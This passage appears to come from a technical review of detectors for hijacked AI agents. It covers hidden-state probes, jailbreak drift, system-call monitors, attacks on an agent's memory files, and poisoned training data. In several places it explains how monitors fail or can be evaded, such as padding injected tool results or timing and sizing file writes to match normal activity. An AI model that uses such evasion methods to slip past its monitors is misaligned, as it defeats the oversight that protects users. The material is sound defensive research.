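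Li and colleagues call their work a cautionary case study and stress its limits. It covers one main model and one benchmark, and with only 20 test tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the tool-result probe runs from 0.63 to 0.90. They added the scrambled and harmless banners only after seeing the 0.998 result. The labels also record whether a step contained an injection, not whether the agent obeyed it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a one-class detector would catch a hijack, but they show that a probe's success on hidden states doesn't carry over to a distance computed from them.

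### Drift during generation

A detector can also score hidden states while the model writes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *TrajGuard* to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They tested four open chat models, not agents.

Researchers measured how far a language model's hidden states were from those produced by benign instructions. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the states often overlapped with the benign ones, because such prompts disguise the harmful request. As the model wrote its harmful answer, the states moved away from the benign ones and towards those produced by openly malicious instructions. This happened almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

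This suggests that a detector with only a benign reference might notice a jailbreak partway through the answer. Liu and colleagues present the distances from the benign reference as plots, however, and their detection results come from a system that also uses malicious examples. Its score for a hidden state h is

d_B(h) − d_M(h)

where d_B is the Mahalanobis distance from benign instructions and d_M is the distance from malicious ones. If both distances are squared, this difference equals twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between two bell curves, plus a constant. TrajGuard is therefore close to the Neyman-Pearson test, which requires an estimate of the attack distribution.

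TrajGuard uses malicious as well as benign data, so it is not a one-class detector, although Liu and colleagues call it "training-free". They reduced each hidden state to 64 dimensions and fitted the two references on 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. They used a separate set of jailbreaks to choose the eight layers that the system monitors. Only the alarm threshold came from benign data alone. They set it at the 99.5th percentile of benign scores, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%.

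The system averages its score over recent tokens and layers. If this average stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model judges whether the answer so far is unsafe. On Vicuna-7B, this reduced the average success rate of 12 kinds of jailbreak from 75% to 5%.

Much of the system's precision comes from the judge. On harmless requests, many of them chosen because they sound dangerous, the false-positive rate was 1.0 percentage points higher than the undefended model's with the judge and 18.4 points higher without it. The score triggered the judge 0.47 times per request on that set, compared with 0.06 times on ordinary instructions. Even 0.06 is far above the 0.5% target, perhaps because every token in an answer is another chance of a false alarm. The score uses 10,000 malicious examples and still often flags harmless answers on sensitive topics,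 so a score based only on distance from benign instructions would probably do worse.

It is also unclear whether the drift would occur in a hijacked agent. A jailbroken model writes harmful instructions, which differ in meaning from ordinary answers, whereas a hijacked agent can do harm by writing an ordinary email, such as one that sends a security code to an attacker.

### What "benign-trained" means

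Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, used AgentDojo to test probes trained only on runs without attacks. The probes learned from two labelled classes, correct and incorrect tool calls, so this is not one-class detection. They labelled each call by comparing it with a reference solution, then trained a logistic regression to predict from the hidden state just before the call whether it would be incorrect.

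"Benign" here means that no attacker was present, while the labels mark the agent's own mistakes. Bhandari and Lingthep did not test a one-class version, which would fit a mean and covariance either to all attack-free steps, including mistakes, or only to the correct ones.

The table shows how well the probes ranked incorrect calls above correct ones on tasks they had not been trained on. The last column gives the AUROC of a simpler signal, token entropy, under system override, the condition in which the probes did worst. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model was about each token as it wrote the tool call.

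| Model | No attack | Prompt injection | Tool poisoning | System override | Token entropy, system override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.699 | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.575 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.431 | 0.758 |

The probes' performance was already mediocre, and prompt injection and tool poisoning barely changed it. Under system override, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B did worse than chance, while token entropy worked about as well as before. Of 72 comparisons between the probes and three simpler measures of uncertainty, six showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. All six were for Qwen2.5-14B under system override and favoured the uncertainty measures.

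Bhandari and Lingthep don't know why the probe failed there. The conflicting instructions may have moved all the hidden states, both correct and incorrect, into a region where the boundary learned from attack-free runs no longer applied. A one-class detector might well raise an alarm after such a shift, but the experiment can't show this because it measures the ranking of errors, not the detection of attacks.

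### Position and length

Hidden states change for many harmless reasons, including how far a conversation has progressed. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) showed how much such changes can distort a detector. They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs from each of six open models and trained probes using Dong and colleagues' procedure, in which the negative examples are moments when the model has not just read an injection.

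In the standard evaluation, the negative examples come from other points in the attacked runs. An injection tends to arrive at a predictable point and make the tool result longer, so a classifier can do well by tracking only position and length. Kale and Vishwanath built such a classifier from four numbers describing the position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. Without using the language model, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Position alone gave 0.80 to 0.86.

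They then tested the probes on "clean twins", the same moments in runs of the same tasks without an injection. In familiar applications, the probes flagged a median of 80% of these twins at the default threshold, so they must have been reacting to something else in the hidden state. Position is the obvious candidate. The evidence for length is less direct. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an injection, but those notices shared both the length and the formatting of the attacks, so the test can't separate the two effects.

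This complicates an argument by Dong and colleagues, who used the gap between training and held-out performance to judge how much a probe relied on shortcuts. The gap narrowed as they added training data, but a shortcut that works equally well in the training and test sets leaves no gap. The probes also learned something about injections, since they still ranked real attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87.

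A one-class detector can score late steps or long conversations as unusual, even though it doesn't learn to associate them with attacks. Suppose one measurement in the hidden state rises by 0.5 with each step of a run and otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the positions of benign steps have a mean of 4 and a variance of 3, the measurement has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 across those steps. The detector raises an alarm at 2.576 standard deviations from the mean.

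At step 10 of a long but legitimate run, the measurement is typically 5. That is 3 standard deviations above the overall mean, so the detector raises a false alarm. If an injection at step 2 raises the measurement from its usual 1 to 2.5, it is only 0.5 standard deviations from the overall mean, and the detector misses the injection.

Comparing each step with benign steps at the same position corrects both mistakes. The legitimate step is then exactly average, and the injected one is 3 standard deviations too high. To do this with whole hidden states, a defender can use benign runs to fit a regression that predicts the hidden state h from a short list c of facts such as the step number and text lengths:

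h = a + Bc + r

The residual r is the part of the hidden state that these facts don't explain. The detector fits a mean and covariance to the residuals of benign steps, then scores a new step by its residual.

One of Kale and Vishwanath's experiments supports this idea, although they didn't test a one-class detector of this kind. Adding clean twins, which are harmless examples from the same stage of the conversation, to the training data reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions reduced them only to 45%.

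A detector can also compare hidden states from just before and just after the model reads a tool result, as the earlier detector TaskTracker does. This holds most of the conversation fixed, although a longer result may still cause a larger change.

A detector that conditions on length may miss a suspicious change in length, such as when a tool that normally returns 50 words suddenly returns 5,000. A defender could monitor length separately to catch this. The regression also has to extrapolate when a run is longer than any in the training data, and its predictions may then be badly wrong.

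The threshold matters too. Kale and Vishwanath set it so that a probe flagged 1% of a new application's own normal tool results. This excluded most clean twins, and the standard probes still caught a median of 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. Calibration on local benign data can therefore hide much of the problem, at least for supervised probes, which scored successful attacks even higher than clean twins.

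For a one-class detector, the same calibration would limit the overall number of false alarms, but most of them could still occur in long runs. The defender could calibrate separately for groups of steps with similar positions and lengths. With conformal p-values, a 1% false-alarm limit requires at least 99 benign examples in each group, ideally each from a different run. Long runs are usually scarce, so their groups may be hard to fill.

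## Watching the operating system beneath the agent

A tool can do things that never appear in the agent's own log, as the audit.py script did when it created an unauthorised directory, but the operating system keeps a lower-level record. Ordinary programs can't use the disk or the network directly, so they make requests, known as system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program makes calls such as "open" and "read" to get data from a file, and "connect" and "sendto" to send it elsewhere. A script that an agent runs has to make the same calls, even if its name looks harmless in the log.

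Monitoring the operating system works only on a machine the defender controls. If a tool runs on another company's server, the local record shows little more than a network connection.

### Short sequences of system calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed describing a program's normal behaviour by the short-range order of its system calls. They first recorded which calls followed which within a few steps. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, instead stored whole windows of consecutive calls, a method now called STIDE (sequence time-delay embedding).

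Suppose a normal run makes these seven calls, where "mmap" maps a file into memory:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

A window of three calls slides along the run one call at a time. It has five positions, but the first and last contain the same calls, so the database stores four sequences:

- open, read, mmap
- read, mmap, mmap
- mmap, mmap, open
- mmap, open, read

In a new run, the fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". The detector looks up each window in the database:

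| Window in the new run | In the database? |
|---|---|
| open, read, mmap | Yes |
| read, mmap, open | No |
| mmap, open, open | No |
| open, open, read | No |
| open, read, mmap | Yes |

Three of the five windows are new, so the mismatch rate is 60%. One changed call caused all three mismatches because each of those windows contains it.

Forrest and colleagues recorded over 1.5 million system calls while the mail program sendmail handled 112 test messages. A database of about 1,500 entries was enough to describe these calls. When they compared other common programs with this database, roughly 5% to 32% of those programs' call sequences were abnormal, so each program needs its own database.

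Hofmeyr and colleagues chose privileged system programs partly because, unlike human users, these programs do a limited range of things and change little over time. An agent with access to a command line is more like a user, since it may compile code in the morning and convert spreadsheets in the afternoon.

The method also ignores the arguments of each call. Reading a shopping list and reading a password file can produce exactly the same sequence.

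### Attacks on an agent's own files

A self-hosted agent runs on the user's machine and keeps its memory, instructions and configuration in files there. It has to update some of these files to do its job, so an attacker who hijacks it can use the same permission to make changes that affect later sessions. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested how well operating-system defences handle such attacks.

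The catalogue covers three targets (memory, instructions and configuration) and four kinds of change (overwriting, adding, deleting, and changing permissions so that the agent can't read a file). Changes range in size from a whole file down to four bytes or less. This gives 23 workable combinations, which the catalogue breaks down into 43 specific operations, such as deleting MEMORY.md.

The test set contains 55 attack runs. In 35, the model made the harmful change itself after receiving a poisoned message, file or tool result. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the operation directly with the agent's permissions. Those 20 test whether a detector notices the damage, but not whether an injection could have caused it.

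Chen and colleagues used four workloads for normal activity: coding, research questions, system operations and general assistance. On average, the coding agent changed 0.15 of its own files or groups of files per run, and the operations agent changed 2.09. The researchers fitted the detectors on 176 clean runs and measured false alarms on 60 others, including 32 in which the agent legitimately changed its own files.

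Four of the detectors learned only from clean runs:

- **STIDE** used windows of six calls and a separate profile for each workload. One unseen window was enough to raise an alarm.
- **UNICORN**, a detector from 2020, uses a provenance graph, which links processes to the files and other resources they act on. It raised an alarm when a run's graph was at least three standard deviations from normal for its workload.
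- **The pooled baseline** checked the size and timing of each write against clean runs from all four workloads.
- **The workload-specific baseline** did the same with clean runs from one workload at a time.

For each file and type of operation, both baselines use the score

max(|δ − μₛ| / σₛ, |q − μₜ| / σₜ)

Here δ is the change in file size, q is the logarithm of the time since the last such write, and each μ is a mean and each σ a standard deviation, both computed from clean runs. A score of 2 or more raises an alarm. If additions to a memory file average 200 bytes with a standard deviation of 50, an addition of 320 bytes scores at least 2.4.

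The table also includes AIDE, a file-integrity checker that flags any change to the agent's files and learns nothing about what is normal.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Clean runs flagged | Clean runs flagged when the agent changed none of its files |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIDE | 55 of 55 (100%) | 58 of 60 (97%) | 26 of 28 |
| UNICORN | 35 of 41 (85%) | 35 of 47 (74%) | 8 of 20 |
| Pooled baseline | 19 of 23 (83%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | 0 of 28 |
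| Workload-specific baseline | 20 of 23 (87%) | 7 of 60 (12%) | 0 of 28 |
| AIDE | 52 of 55 (95%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | 0 of 28 |

STIDE caught every attack because it flagged nearly everything. If 2% of runs were attacked, about 2% of its alarms would be correct, which is no better than picking runs at random. Its alarm rule was very strict, and a long run has many chances to include an ordinary window that is missing from the profile. Hofmeyr and colleagues proposed counting mismatches partly because nobody can record every normal variation. A higher threshold might therefore have done better, and call sequences may still contain useful information.

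UNICORN's figures exclude runs whose graphs it could not process. Among the remaining runs, it flagged all 27 clean ones in which the agent changed its own files.

The two baselines look much better, but they can score only writes with a measurable size, which leaves out 32 of the 55 attacks. The workload-specific baseline caught 36% of all 55. At a 2% attack rate, about 6% of its alarms would be correct. Its small advantage over the pooled baseline could easily be chance, because the 60 clean runs came from only 20 scenarios, each repeated three times. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate is 0% to 27% for the workload-specific baseline and 5% to 32% for the pooled one.

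Chen and colleagues also trained three small supervised models on the attacks that the baselines could score. The models flagged three to seven clean runs, but caught only 13 to 15 of the 23 attacks.

### When two writes look identical

A better threshold or more training data might fix some of these mistakes, but can't fix those where a harmful write and a legitimate one give the detector the same input.

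Suppose an agent adds one of these lines to its memory file:

- The landlord's account number is 20418833
- The landlord's account number is 59027146

The user supplied the first number and an attacker supplied the second. The baselines work from records of the file, the type of operation, the change in size, the change in permissions and the time since the last such write. Both lines could produce the record

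(MEMORY.md, write, +42 bytes, no change, 3,600 seconds)

Let π(x) be the input a detector receives for an operation x, and let f be any rule that turns this input into a score. If an attack a and a legitimate operation ℓ satisfy

π(a) = π(ℓ)

then f(π(a)) = f(π(ℓ)). The detector must flag both or neither. This is the extreme case of overlap between benign and attack distributions. Labelled attacks wouldn't help, since the result holds for every f, however the defender chose it.

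The same argument applies to blocking. Three of the access controls that Chen and colleagues tested stopped all six ways of tampering with the memory file, but they also stopped a legitimate update that the operator had approved.

A more detailed system record doesn't necessarily help either. The researchers compared 21 harmful writes with 21 clean runs of the same tasks. In all 42 cases, the records identified the changed file and showed that the agent had changed it. In 13 cases from each group, the researchers could also check whether the agent had read a particular file before writing. The records showed that it had in 12 of the attacks and all 13 clean runs.

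The argument covers only exact matches, and the detection results don't measure how common those are. The baselines caught most of the harmful writes they could score, so many of these writes were unusual in size or timing. But an attacker can often choose the size of an edit, and the experiment didn't test attacks timed for busy periods or split into many small writes.

To tell two matching writes apart, a detector needs information that differs between them. Chen and colleagues suggest using the file's role, the agent's current task and whether the agent is in a phase when it should be updating its files. The file's role can't help here because it is the same for both account numbers. The task could help, because an agent asked to summarise a web page has no obvious reason to record a new account for the landlord. Another option is to send every legitimate update through a trusted program,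 so that a direct write stands out. Their results don't establish which combination would be enough.

If the detector also received the text, the two inputs would differ, but the detector would still need a way to tell which account number is right. A record of where the number came from, like the one Agent-Sentry keeps, could distinguish a number typed by the user from one on a web page. The operating system can't always supply that record. In 8 of the 21 harmful writes, the planted content arrived in a user message or over the network, so there was no file read to trace. A poisoned user message would also have the same source label as a genuine one.

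### Combining system and agent records

System calls don't show what a write means, and agent logs don't show what a script does, so a defender might want both. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, from September 2026, measures how much combining them helps. Its dataset has 4,047 sessions, each with a system-call trace, the list of available tools and the agent's full transcript. Each session ran in its own container, an isolated software environment, so its trace could include only calls from that session.

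The attacks include tampered tools, poisoned files and web pages, and harmful user requests. The researchers grouped them into seven families, then trained each detector on six and tested it on the seventh. Ten detectors received the agent-level records, the system-call records or both. The table gives the average AUROC for one detector of each type.

| Detector | Agent records | System calls | Both |
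|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN, a network pre-trained on tables | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted with labelled examples | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

Adding system calls to the agent records raised AUROC for all ten detectors, by between 0.05 and 0.24. Seven of them performed best with both. The fine-tuned Llama model did much better with system calls alone than with both, so extra records can also make a detector worse.

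The benefit of monitoring system calls depends on the attack. When the training data included every type, the average AUROC for detecting credential theft through a log file was 0.586 with agent records and 0.976 with system calls, because the transcript showed neither the reading nor the logging of the credentials. Agent records did better on attacks that plant a misleading reference in retrieved text, at 0.906 against 0.703 for system calls.

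The researchers' labelling method may favour system calls. A session counted as malicious only if a rule found evidence that the attack had taken effect, and 70 of the 141 attack designs had rules based on system calls alone. The researchers checked this on the 239 malicious sessions whose main evidence appeared at least partly in the agent records. System calls still gave better results for the fine-tuned language models and the networks pre-trained on tables, so the labels probably don't explain the whole advantage.

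All the detectors in the table used labelled attacks. The study's one-class detector is a recurrent network trained to predict the next system call in benign sessions. Its AUROC averaged 0.517 across the seven families, barely better than chance, and ranged from 0.38 to 0.68.

The lack of attack examples may not be the main reason the one-class network did poorly. Three supervised networks given the raw system calls reached only 0.553 to 0.578, while another given a short summary of each session reached 0.836. The one-class network also used raw calls, so its result doesn't show how well a one-class detector would do with summaries.

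Simple totals from those sessions are not very promising for detection. The median benign session and the median malicious session each started seven programs and contacted 11 external addresses. The top 1% of sessions differed, with at least 63 program starts in benign sessions and 23,453 in malicious ones. For each of the seven totals for which the paper gives percentiles, an alarm set at the benign 99th percentile would catch between 1% and 10% of the malicious sessions. A one-class detector would have to find unusual combinations of these totals to do much better.

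Harmless differences between agents can also change the totals. When the researchers tested the trained detectors on a different agent, TabPFN's AUROC with both kinds of record was only 0.662. They traced the drop to one measurement, the number of temporary files and folders used. The original agent's software used some in every session, but the new agent used none in 57% of its sessions.

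## New tools, changed tasks and impure training data

A harmless difference in software misled TabPFN, and a one-class detector faces the same risk whenever its agent changes, because it learns what is normal from past runs. Some of those runs may also have been unnoticed attacks, which it would then learn as normal.

### How harmless changes affect scores

If the customer-support agent gets a new language model, it might do the same jobs but check its work more often, which would shift the scores of all its runs. In the earlier bell-curve example, a shift of one standard deviation raised the false-positive rate from 1% to about 6%. An update can also make the detector too lenient. If the new version's measurements vary half as much as before, an attack at x = 2 is four of the new standard deviations from the new average but still below the old threshold of 2.576.

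A new tool affects only the runs that use it. If the agent starts issuing vouchers in 15% of its runs, an automaton trained on runs without the voucher tool will raise a false alarm on at least 15% of runs. A new task can also cause false alarms if it uses familiar tools in an unfamiliar order.

New users can raise the false-positive rate even if they request no new kinds of task. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of short lookups and 5% of long reports, and 90% of runs are lookups and the rest are reports. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.95%. If another department starts using the agent and half of all runs become reports, the rate rises to 2.75%.

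Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *CAShift*, measured how harmless changes affect detectors that read system-call logs from cloud software. They collected 27,000 normal traces and 2,500 attack traces, then tested detectors such as DeepLog and autoencoders after a change of application, software version or cloud architecture. F1 fell by 17% on average and by up to 34%. The logs came from cloud applications rather than AI agents, and the F1 figures don't show whether the detectors missed more attacks or raised more false alarms.

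*Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (2025) found that detectors based on graph networks gave inflated anomaly scores to new but harmless categories of node, and that the presence of these nodes also disturbed the scores of familiar ones. In an agent's trace, one call to a new tool could therefore make the ordinary steps around it look suspicious.

### Eleven evaluations and a synthetic benchmark

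Abbasi and colleagues studied how such changes affect detectors that read agent traces. Every detector they trained learned from labelled attacks, so none was a one-class detector.

Abbasi and colleagues began by auditing eleven published evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, Trajectory Guard and Skynet. They found these through targeted searches, not a systematic review, so they may have missed others. In the test sets that included both benign and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four evaluations reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Eight tested some change in conditions, but usually a limited one. For example, Dang replaced a fifth of the tools in one test of Praetor, but only on benign traffic.

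Their own experiments used two sets of traces. The first was the AgentDojo recordings described earlier, which include only 392 benign runs. The second came from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), for which Llama 3.3 70B wrote 12,536 traces, including the tool results and a label for every step. No agent carried out the tasks. The traces cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work, and the five domains have no tools in common.

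AgentDrift has 4,000 benign traces, 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 attacks that the agent resists and 1,500 hard negatives, which are harmless runs that look suspicious. In one hard negative, a retrieved email contains a request to send a document to the company's own audit address.

Using one model to write everything left patterns in the data. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that 28.9% of the planted instructions contain an address at the same fictitious domain, and that 75.3% of the hard negatives mention $5,000. The invented users also help predict an example's category. A program that predicts the category each test user appeared in most often in the training data is right 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always answering "no attack".

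The table shows how well each detector ranked hijacked runs above harmless ones. AlignmentCheck is a prompt released by Meta. It contains the user's request and the agent's calls so far, and a language model uses it to judge whether the latest call serves a goal the user did not set. AlignmentCheck needs no training on either benchmark.

| Detector | Input | AUROC on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo |
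|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | Ten features, such as the number of calls and the length of results | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tools model | The same features, plus the number of calls to each tool | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence network | The same features, plus the order of tools | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| DriftNet reimplementation | A vector for the text of each step | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
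| Word model | Words and word pairs in the full trace | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | The request and tool calls, but not the results | 0.856 | 0.930 (untrained) | – |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The request and tool calls, but not the results | 0.817 | 0.934 (untrained) | – |

Abbasi and colleagues set each trained detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in its training data, and did not adjust it on the test data. This procedure also needs labelled attacks. At its threshold, the behaviour and tools model caught 77.1% of AgentDrift's test attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless runs. At a 2% attack rate, those figures give the precision of 0.076 mentioned earlier, or 12.2 false alarms for every attack caught.

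That precision depends heavily on the kind of benign runs the model sees. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs but 38.7% of hard negatives. Precision would be 0.117 if all the benign runs were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. A false-positive rate measured on routine requests is therefore a poor guide to a deployment whose users often make odd-looking requests.

### Why unknown tools reverse the rankings

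Tool coverage is the share of test calls whose tool occurs in the benign training runs:

κ = calls to known tools / all calls

Abbasi and colleagues hid a random selection of tool names from the detectors at test time to lower coverage without changing anything else. The table gives the resulting AUROCs on AgentDrift.

| Tool coverage | Behaviour model | Behaviour and tools model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 |
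| 78% | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| 48% | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| 23% | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 |

Tool counts improve detection when the tools are familiar, make no clear difference near 50% coverage, and worsen detection below that. The sequence network's score fell further, from 0.936 to 0.674, taking it from best to worst of these three detectors. Its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

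The sequence network learns a vector for each tool and has one spare vector for any tool it doesn't recognise. Every tool in the training data is known, so the network never learns how to use the spare one, and an unknown tool's effect on the score is arbitrary. When the researchers held out a whole domain, the network's tool input raised the scores of harmless runs by an average of 6.5 compared with training. The scores are log-odds, so an increase of 6.5 turns an estimated 1-in-1,000 chance of attack into about 40%.

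The failure of the simpler model can be written out. Its score is

g = w_B · z_B + w_A · z_A + b

where z_B holds the behavioural features, z_A holds the tool counts and the w's are learned weights. If a run uses only unknown tools, every count is zero. Each such run therefore has the same z_A, and the middle term adds the same amount to every score. In the held-out domains this amount was 1.65 to 1.90, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by between five and seven. Adding a constant leaves the ranking alone but pushes harmless runs over the threshold. The ranking suffers because training chose w_B to work together with the tool counts, and these weights do worse alone than those of a model that never had the counts.

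To remedy this, Abbasi and colleagues used dropout, replacing each tool name with "unknown" 20% of the time during training so that the sequence network could learn to rely on its other inputs. With no known tools, the network's AUROC was 0.794 with dropout and 0.674 without it. With dropout, its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, and it did no worse on familiar tools.

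Dropout doesn't solve the threshold problem in general. The DriftNet reimplementation encodes tool names as text, so it has no untrained input, but holding out web browsing still raised its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 10.6%, and holding out banking cut its detection rate to 34.5%. When the researchers reset thresholds on 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain, the behaviour and tools model still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless runs, and the sequence network caught only 12% to 27% of attacks at a 2% attack rate.

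### Moving to another benchmark

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and coverage was 7.5%. But unknown tools can't fully explain the results, because the word model and the DriftNet reimplementation failed too.

The same kinds of detector did much better when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the recordings do contain usable signals. Some of those signals are suspiciously easy to detect. Five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in no benign run, and searching for them gives an AUROC of 0.998. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appears in 74% of benign training traces but only 5% of attacked ones. A detector can therefore score well on either benchmark by learning how the benchmark's creators wrote the data.

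The length of tool results is another weak signal, because an attacker can control it. Attacked runs in AgentDrift tend to have short results. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected result, the sequence network's detection rate fell from 68% to zero. They did not test whether agents would still obey the padded injections.

AlignmentCheck transferred well, perhaps because it judges each call against the user's request and doesn't read the tool results. However, Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may overstate how well it transfers. Its alarms would also be hard to use because most would be false. With Llama, Meta's decision rule caught 90.0% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and flagged 17.3% of benign ones, which gives a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude, precision was 0.320 on AgentDojo and 0.054 on AgentDrift.

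### What applies to one-class detectors

Rare attacks lower the precision of any detector, including a one-class detector, as a matter of arithmetic. One-class detectors are also sensitive to the mix of harmless runs, probably more than other detectors, because they are built to flag unusual requests, and some harmless requests are unusual.

The unknown-tool problem also affects any other one-class detector that learns a separate vector for each tool. A network that predicts the next call, for example, would make equally arbitrary predictions after a call to an unfamiliar tool. Simpler detectors fail more predictably. An automaton rejects every call to a new tool, while a detector that counts only calls to known tools ignores those calls.

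Dropout is a more doubtful remedy for a one-class detector than for a supervised one, which can treat an unknown tool as neutral because it has learned other signs of an attack. An unfamiliar tool may be the only evidence a one-class detector gets. Many of the data-theft attempts that Praetor blocked ended with a call to such a tool. A defender could instead check each tool against a list of those the company has installed, and use dropout only for new tools on that list.

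The reversal depended on weights learned from labelled attacks, so a direct test is needed to show whether one-class rankings would also reverse near 50% coverage. The reversal may not hold for all supervised detectors either. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one AgentDojo application at a time, adding tool counts did not consistently make detection worse.

The transfer failure is also weak evidence about one-class detectors. A one-class detector fitted on AgentDrift would probably score almost every AgentDojo run as unusual, and nobody knows how it would rank them. But a defender would have no reason to use it without refitting, which takes only benign runs from the new setting. A fairer test would fit the detector on benign AgentDojo runs from some applications, add a few benign runs from another application, and measure how many it needs before its rankings and threshold work there.

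### When the training data contain attacks

Refitting on local runs works only if those runs are benign. Suppose an agent sends an average of 100 KB per run, with a standard deviation of 10 KB, and a detector raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the average. The table shows how the alarm threshold changes if its 100 training runs include attacks that each sent 200 KB.

| Attacks among 100 training runs | Average | Standard deviation | Alarm limit |
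|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 KB | 10 KB | 130 KB |
| 2 | 102 KB | 17 KB | 153 KB |
| 10 | 110 KB | 31 KB | 204 KB |

Two attacks in the training data are enough to make the detector miss a later theft of 150 KB. With ten, it accepts an exact repeat of those attacks.

Robust fitting uses estimates that a few extreme values hardly affect. It replaces the average with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.48 times the median distance from the median, which equals the standard deviation for a bell curve. With ten attacks in the training data, this gives a limit of about 136 KB instead of 204 KB. It works because the attacks are a minority with extreme values, and it would do little about attacks that send 120 KB.

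Trimming means fitting the detector, discarding the most unusual runs and fitting it again. Discarding 10% of the runs would remove all ten attacks and restore the limit to about 130 KB. But if there were only two attacks, it would also remove eight legitimate runs, which would tend to be rare jobs such as the year-end audit. The limit would then fall to about 125 KB, and false alarms would be roughly four times as common as with clean data.

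The filter is also vulnerable, because the defender has to fit it on the contaminated data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) examined five filters of this kind. An attacker who adds enough similar examples changes what the filter flags as unusual.

Neural networks may need cleaner training data than simple statistical methods do. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that they easily memorise anomalous patterns, and that making extra training examples from existing ones can spread the contamination. For example, if one of Skynet's training runs were an unnoticed hijack, the supposedly harmless variant made from it would also contain the hijack.

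Contamination can also affect the detection threshold if attacks get into the calibration data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) contaminates up to 10% of the training data but keeps the calibration data clean, and acknowledges that this may be optimistic. If 2% of the calibration runs are attacks and they have the highest scores, a threshold meant to flag the top 1% of runs will fall among the attack scores, and the detector will miss about half of similar attacks.

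### Cleaning data by vote

In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, proposed a way to clean training data without labels. They assumed that any particular attack shows up only briefly in a long recording. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the recording into short periods and train a separate detector on each.
2. Have all these detectors judge every item in the training data.
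3. Remove any item that more than a share V of them consider abnormal.
4. Train the final detector on what is left.

A detector trained on data from a period that contains an attack may accept that attack, but the other detectors should outvote it. The method fails if the attack has contaminated at least a fraction 1 − V of the periods.

The method was tested on 500 hours of network traffic from three servers, divided into three-hour periods. Anagram, a detector that looks for unfamiliar byte sequences, caught none of the attacks when trained on the raw traffic. When trained on the cleaned traffic, it caught all of them, with false-positive rates of 0.10% to 0.34% per packet. On the busiest server, about one alarm in nine was real. A second detector, Payl, improved less. Its detection rates after cleaning were 61% to 87%, and its false-positive rate rose on two of the three servers.

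The researchers reported results for values of V that maximised detection, so known attacks influenced the setting. They also tested an attack that breaks the method's main assumption. When they planted one attack packet in every period and in the data for the final detector, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%.

Cretu and colleagues suggested that organisations could share models of the abnormal data they had removed, since an attacker would struggle to target all of them at once. This might work less well for agents, because many organisations' agents can read the same poisoned web page. Voting also removes rare but legitimate work from the training data. Cretu and colleagues intended this because they thought infrequent data did not belong in a model of normal traffic, but an agent's rare jobs may be the ones its users don't want interrupted.

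A language model could also check the training runs, but the results from AgentDrift are discouraging. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama review the finished traces, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, largely because their harmless content looked suspicious. Such a filter would remove the unusual legitimate runs that a one-class detector most needs.

### Updating the definition of normal

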